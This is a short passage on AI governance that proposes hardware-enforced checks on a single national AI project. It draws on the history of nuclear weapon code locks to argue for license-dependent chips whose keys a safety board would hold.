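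A sole project could make its checks harder to cancel by building them into hardware. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered code locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that whoever held one could not use it without a code from higher up. Such a lock should be set by someone other than the people it restrains, because it can become a formality. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the Air Force set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years, though the Air Force denied this.

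The AI version would be a chip that stops working unless someone renews its license. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses such chips mainly as a way to enforce treaties, but a safety board could also hold the keys to a national project's chips. Firing the board would leave the project without a working license until someone replaced the keys or the chips. RAND expects the technology to take several years to develop and install, so a government would have to begin well before giving one developer a monopoly.
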